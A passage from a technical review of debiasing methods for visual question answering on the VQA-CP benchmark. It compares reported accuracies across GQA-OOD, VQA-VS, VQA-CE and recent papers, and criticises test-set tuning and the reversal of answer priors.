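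Clark and colleagues also disclosed that they tuned the entropy penalty of Learned-Mixin+H on the test set, which they called "an important caveat". For the main models, they used existing settings, with no further tuning or early stopping. Teney and colleagues' audit has only one row for Learned-Mixin, so it doesn't separate the two versions. In Clark and colleagues' runs, the baseline scored 39.18%, Learned-Mixin 48.69% and Learned-Mixin+H 52.05%, so about 9.5 of the 12.9 points gained came without the disclosed tuning.

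Clark and colleagues also tested Learned-Mixin where reversing a bias would not help. To a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they added a symbol that indicated the right answer 80% of the time in training but was random in the test. Learned-Mixin raised test accuracy from 69.36% to 76.29%, close to the 78.94% of a model trained without the bias. So the method can remove a bias, at least one this simple, but its VQA-CP results can't show whether it did so there.

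The other defence is that some methods did improve on other questions, where reversal helps least. Teney and colleagues argue that most published results understate what the methods can do, because researchers tuned them for overall accuracy. Their supplement lists results for three methods trained and tested on other questions alone:

| Method | VQA-CP test, baseline → method | Held-out in-domain set, baseline → method |
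|---|---|---|
| Actively Seeking | 31.09% → 34.25% | 45.46% → 46.79% |
| Gradient supervision | 43.33% → 44.70% | 54.74% → 56.10% |
| Unshuffling | 43.33% → 48.06% | 54.74% → 53.98% |

Unshuffling has the largest test gain but loses a little in-domain accuracy. The other two methods improved on both sets, so they did more than trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

But these gains depend heavily on the baseline. On the same test, Teney and colleagues' plain UpDn (45.96%) beat gradient supervision, and their random-image regularizer (47.95%) came within 0.11 points of Unshuffling, too small a difference to be meaningful.

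Damien Teney co-wrote all three of these methods, and the paper exempts the same three from its complaint about tuning for overall accuracy. But the paper still includes unfavorable evidence about them. It acknowledges that Unshuffling does best on VQA-CP when using the question prefixes from the dataset's construction, and the supplement lists the UpDn scores that make the gains look smaller.

Teney and colleagues didn't rerun the published methods, and for only two of the nine does their comparison include an in-domain score from the same model that was tested on VQA-CP. Grand and Belinkov's method lost a lot of in-domain accuracy. Gradient supervision, trained on all questions, scored 64.5% on the test's yes/no questions and still scored 77.8% in-domain, less than two points below UpDn, so it doesn't seem to reverse its priors. For the other seven, the claim that they gained from the flaw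 is an inference from how they work and which questions they improved on. The inference is strong for Learned-Mixin+H, whose yes/no accuracy on VQA v2 fell to the level of guessing, and weaker for RUBi, which lost only about two points on VQA v2 in Si and colleagues' comparison.

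## Do the gains hold on other tests, and did practice change?

The gains mostly disappear on other tests. When researchers trained the debiasing methods of 2019 to 2021 on data with natural answer priors, they gained less than a point on questions with unusual answers and often lost accuracy. Practice seems to have changed little. In three VQA-CP papers from 2025 and 2026, most of the improvement still comes from yes/no and number questions.

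### What Teney and colleagues recommended

Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP one of several useful benchmarks. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, they asked researchers to test the same trained model both in-domain and out-of-distribution, with a held-out set like the one Teney and colleagues used. They called retraining on VQA v2 to measure in-domain accuracy "not acceptable".

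Teney et al. also recommended analysing only the "other" questions, those without yes/no or number answers, because they are harder to game. Training on these questions alone roughly halves training time and usually raises accuracy on them slightly.

Finally, Teney et al. wanted researchers to show where an improvement comes from by tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, averaging small gains over several runs, and checking that a regularizer's effect grows with its weight. The last check would not have caught the flaw in VQA-CP, because increasing the weight of their own random-image regularizer also raised the overall test score.

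The recommendations do not cover which data to use for model selection. Teney and colleagues criticised using the test set, but they also thought that in-domain data cannot predict out-of-distribution accuracy.

For future benchmarks, Teney et al. proposed several training and test splits that vary in the kind and strength of shift, with a separate score for each. They also suggested counterfactual examples, in which a change to the question or image should change the answer.

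### Scoring rare answers without changing the training data

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which is based on GQA, a dataset of real photographs with automatically generated questions. They left GQA's training data unchanged and looked for unusual answers in the validation and test data.

They grouped questions by their context, such as questions about the colour of one kind of flower, and kept the groups with uneven answers. Their measure of evenness is normalised entropy,

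*e* = −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i / log *d*,

where *p*_i is the share of answer *i* and *d* is the number of different answers. It equals 1 if all answers are equally common, and they kept groups below 0.9. Within a group, an answer is rare if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer.

Suppose a group has 80 questions with the answer "yes" and 20 with the answer "no". Its normalised entropy is 0.72, so GQA-OOD keeps the group. The average count per answer is 50 and the cutoff for rare answers is 60, so "no" is rare and "yes" is common. A model that always gave the rarer answer would score 100% on this group's rare answers, just as it would on VQA-CP, but zero on the common ones. GQA-OOD reports both scores for the same model, so readers can see that it fails on common answers.

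To check that the rare-answer score detects bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on the balanced and unbalanced versions of GQA. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with the balanced version and 59.8% with the unbalanced one. Accuracy on rare answers fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, and from 24.6% to 18.3% under the strictest definition of rare.

They then tested three bias-reduction methods. Bias Product is a simpler form of Learned-Mixin that gives the answer prior a fixed weight.

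| Method | GQA-OOD, rare answers | GQA-OOD, common answers | VQA-CP, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.1% | 49.1% | 40.1% |
| RUBi | 35.7% | 40.8% | 44.2% |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2% | 35.9% | 52.0% |
| Bias Product | 30.8% | 34.5% | 39.9% |

All three lost between 6 and 12 points on rare answers, far more than the variation between runs. Learned-Mixin, which had the best VQA-CP score in the table, had one of the worst scores on rare answers. If the methods had reversed the models' priors, accuracy should have risen on rare answers and fallen on common ones. It fell on both, so on this dataset the methods seem to have made the models worse at the task overall.

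The comparison is somewhat unfair to Learned-Mixin. Its VQA-CP score matches that of the version with the entropy penalty, which Kervadec and colleagues left out on GQA because results were better without it. They also took the priors from GQA's detailed groups instead of broad question types. Priors that specific may often reveal the answer, which would leave the main model little to learn.

In another experiment, they gave a model a perfect list of the objects in each image instead of a detector's output, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Models may therefore rely on priors partly because their visual recognition is poor. Improving it could help, but the three methods don't try to.

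### Nine shortcuts instead of one

Si and colleagues' VQA-VS benchmark applies the same rule for rare answers to the human-written questions in VQA v2. It groups the questions in nine ways: by question type, by a keyword in the question, by a key object in the image, and by pairs and combinations of these. Each grouping produces its own out-of-distribution test set.

The keyword is the word most strongly associated with the answer, leaving out the words that set the question type. The measure is

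MI(*w*, *a*) = log [ *f*(*w*, *a*) / ( *f*(*w*) *f*(*a*) / *K* ) ],

where *f* counts the examples that contain the word *w*, the answer *a* or both, and *K* is the number of examples. A value of zero means that the word and answer occur together as often as chance predicts. For "What color is the banana?", the keyword is "banana". Si and colleagues chose key objects in the same way.

The data is split at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for in-domain testing. The nine out-of-distribution sets are subsets of the in-domain test set, so the same trained model can be evaluated on all ten. The table shows four-run averages for Learned-Mixin+H, which Si and colleagues call LMH.

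| Test set | UpDn | With LMH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43% | 33.36% | +0.93 |
| Keyword | 45.10% | 43.97% | −1.13 |
| Keyword pair | 56.06% | 54.76% | −1.30 |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29% | 53.23% | −2.06 |
| Key object | 33.39% | 33.72% | +0.33 |
| Key object pair | 41.31% | 41.39% | +0.08 |
| Question type and key object | 46.45% | 46.15% | −0.30 |
| Keyword and key object | 54.29% | 51.14% | −3.15 |
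| All three | 56.92% | 54.97% | −1.95 |
| In-domain | 65.20% | 56.89% | −8.31 |
| VQA-CP | 41.57% | 52.01% | +10.44 |

The question-type set is the fairest test, because LMH targets question-type bias. LMH gained 0.93 points there, less than a tenth of its gain on VQA-CP, although UpDn's score of 32.43% left plenty of room to improve. The small gain on key objects is not independent evidence, since 79% of the question-type set is also in the key-object set.

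Other methods did worse. RUBi lowered its baseline's accuracy from 27.33% to 21.79% on the question-type set, although it raised it from 37.23% to 48.08% on VQA-CP. Si and colleagues also tested LPF, a 2021 method that reduces how much a model learns from frequent examples, at two strengths. Tuning on VQA-CP would favor the stronger setting, which raised accuracy there from 52.07% to 55.67%, but that setting lowered the average over the nine sets from 45.03% to 43.31% and in-domain accuracy from 62.73% to 54.72%.

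LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text and used no debiasing, had the highest average on the nine sets, at 53.70%, compared with 45.85% for LMH. On VQA-CP, LMH scored higher, with 52.01% compared with 47.19% for LXMERT.

### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2's training data for simple rules that predict an answer. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, and it was right for 98% of the matching training examples. They found about 1.12 million such rules, about 90% of which combine question words with objects in the image.

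The VQA-CE test uses the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer, such as a question about a soccer field behind a tennis player. UpDn scored 63.52% on the whole validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples.

Seven bias-reduction methods changed the score on counterexamples by between −1.66 and +0.50 points, although six of them raise UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by 4 to 19 points. RUBi had the largest loss, which Dancette and colleagues reported even though three of them had helped develop the method. The random-image regularizer had the largest gain, but Teney and colleagues had designed it to have no practical use, and half a point is too little to change that assessment.

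VQA-CE is a harsh test for these methods because they target question priors, which are fairly weak in VQA v2, while most of the rules also involve objects. The results are good evidence that the methods don't make models robust in general, but the question-type set in VQA-VS is a better test of whether the methods fix the bias they were built for.

### Which data can researchers use to choose a model?

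Kervadec and colleagues gave GQA-OOD a validation set with the same kind of distribution shift as the test set, so that researchers could tune their methods for rare answers without using the test questions. They saw the lack of a shift as a weakness of in-domain validation data. Si and colleagues disagree, arguing that only in-domain data is legitimate for model selection because nobody knows the new distribution in advance in real use.

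Their model-selection experiment with Zhu and colleagues' method also included a shifted validation set. The scores are averages over their out-of-distribution test sets:

| Data used for selection | UpDn | With Zhu and colleagues' method | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution test sets | 47.08% | 47.32% | 53.97% |
| Separate out-of-distribution validation sets | 46.96% | 47.22% | 53.88% |
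| In-domain validation set | 46.80% | 45.62% | 53.88% |

Selecting models on separate questions made almost no difference as long as those questions had the same shift as the test set. Zhu and colleagues' method beat UpDn only when the selection data had that kind of shift. A shifted validation set therefore prevents overfitting to particular test questions, but not to the shift.

Si and colleagues' rule is the right one for a method that is supposed to handle unknown changes. Its drawback, as Grand and Belinkov had found, is that selecting models on in-domain data favours those with too little regularization. A shifted validation set makes more sense for someone who already has examples from the setting where the model will be used. VQA-VS would also allow a compromise, tuning on one shortcut and testing on the others, but its test sets overlap, so tuning and testing would be less separate.

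### VQA-CP papers from 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers give some idea of current practice, though they are not a survey. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (Peng and Wei, 2025) presents KDAR, which trains a model partly to imitate the answer probabilities of an already debiased model. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* presents IOG-VQA, which models relations between objects and adds a debiasing network. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) presents VDB, which trains separate bias models for yes/no, counting and other questions.

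The table gives each method's accuracy on VQA-CP's test questions, with the gain over that paper's own UpDn baseline in brackets.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDAR | 89.18% (+45.96) | 55.86% (+42.45) | 50.98% (+2.71) | 62.86% (+21.38) |
| IOG-VQA | 89.14% (+46.68) | 42.66% (+30.73) | 50.43% (+5.34) | 60.23% (+20.29) |
| VDB | 89.19% (+46.54) | 52.63% (+40.42) | 50.21% (+4.39) | 61.94% (+22.17) |
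| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% |

Yes/no and number questions account for roughly 85% to 95% of each overall gain, given each category's share of the test set. IOG-VQA scores below blind guessing on number questions.

The yes/no scores on VQA-CP look too high. On VQA v2, where the test data resemble the training data, UpDn scores 81.18% on yes/no questions and VDB scores 72.42% after retraining. It would be odd for a model to process images better on a test designed to be harder. Reversed priors would explain the high scores, since they help on VQA-CP and are nearly useless on VQA v2.

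All three papers use VQA v2 for the in-domain test. The description of IOG-VQA's experiments lists only training and test sets for VQA-CP, and mentions early stopping without specifying which data was used to decide when to stop. The main text on VDB mentions no held-out in-domain set or rule for selecting models. It compares seven weights for one part of the loss and reports that 5 works best. The accuracy at that weight, 59.98%, exactly matches a test score elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison appears to use the test set.

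Zhao and Jiang write that the overall gains of several recent methods "just come from the improved counting accuracy". The published scores largely support this. In Peng and Wei's comparison, Zhu and colleagues' 2020 method scores 29.87% on number questions and 50.03% on "other" questions. VDB's overall score is 4.35 points higher, and number questions account for about 3.4 of those points. On "other" questions, VDB is ahead by only 0.18 points after six years.

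Zhao and Jiang attribute the counting problem to how models represent quantity. In UpDn, the strength of one feature changes steadily with the number of objects. The answer "2" is so common in VQA-CP's training data that it disrupts this order and crowds out "1". Correcting this imbalance could improve counting, or it could just make the model answer "1" more often.

Zhao and Jiang's results on VQA v2 make it doubtful that VDB improves counting. Its accuracy on number questions is 33.73%, against 42.14% for UpDn, and its overall accuracy is 58.05%, against 63.48%. Zhao and Jiang discuss this loss openly and point out that many other papers omit such results. They suggest that the method learns too little from frequent examples, and that counts are easy to mix up because they lie close together in the model's features. They also argue that a model must lose some in-domain accuracy when it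 gives up spurious clues. That is reasonable, but measuring the loss for the model tested on VQA-CP would require a held-out set from VQA-CP.

The IOG-VQA paper lists the random-image regularizer among competing debiasing methods. It also reports the regularizer's VQA v2 scores, with one digit changed, as results on VQA-CP v1.

### Other benchmarks and pretrained models

At least two other datasets, GQA-CP-large and VQA-HAT-CP, follow VQA-CP in changing the answer priors for every question type. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested models on both, as well as on GQA-OOD and VQA-CP. They examined whether models that answered correctly had relied on the relevant parts of the image, but didn't test whether reversing the priors would raise the scores.

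For UpDn and LXMERT, between 64% and 78% of the correct answers on each test lacked good visual grounding by this measure. Imperfect annotations of the relevant regions may explain some of these cases, and Reich and Schultz don't expect the figure to reach zero in practice. But figures this high mean that accuracy on any of the four tests is poor evidence that a model uses the right part of the image. This problem is broader than VQA-CP's reversed priors, and changing the answer distribution doesn't solve it.

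Pretrained models are also hard to test with VQA-CP, which assumes that researchers control which answers a model has seen for each type of question. The pretraining data may include many green bananas, even if VQA-CP's training set has almost none. They may even include the test questions, which come from the public portions of VQA v2. Dancette and colleagues left VQA-CP out of their tests of the pretrained model ViLBERT because ViLBERT's pretraining data were balanced.

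Reich and Schultz dealt with this by pretraining LXMERT again for each dataset to preserve the intended answer distributions. Their LXMERT beat UpDn by only 0.71 points on VQA-CP, compared with 5.62 points in Si and colleagues' tests. The two comparisons use different sets of questions, and the smaller lead could also come from less pretraining data. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about the highest VQA-CP scores from KDAR (71.33%) and VDB (71.72%), both reached with LXMERT.

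Researchers cannot realistically repeat the pretraining of the largest models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* describes these models' pretraining data as "web-scale and opaque", so researchers can only look for overlap with a test afterwards. Zhao and Jiang restrict their method to models trained on biased data, because they expect massive pretraining to reduce the imbalance that the method corrects.
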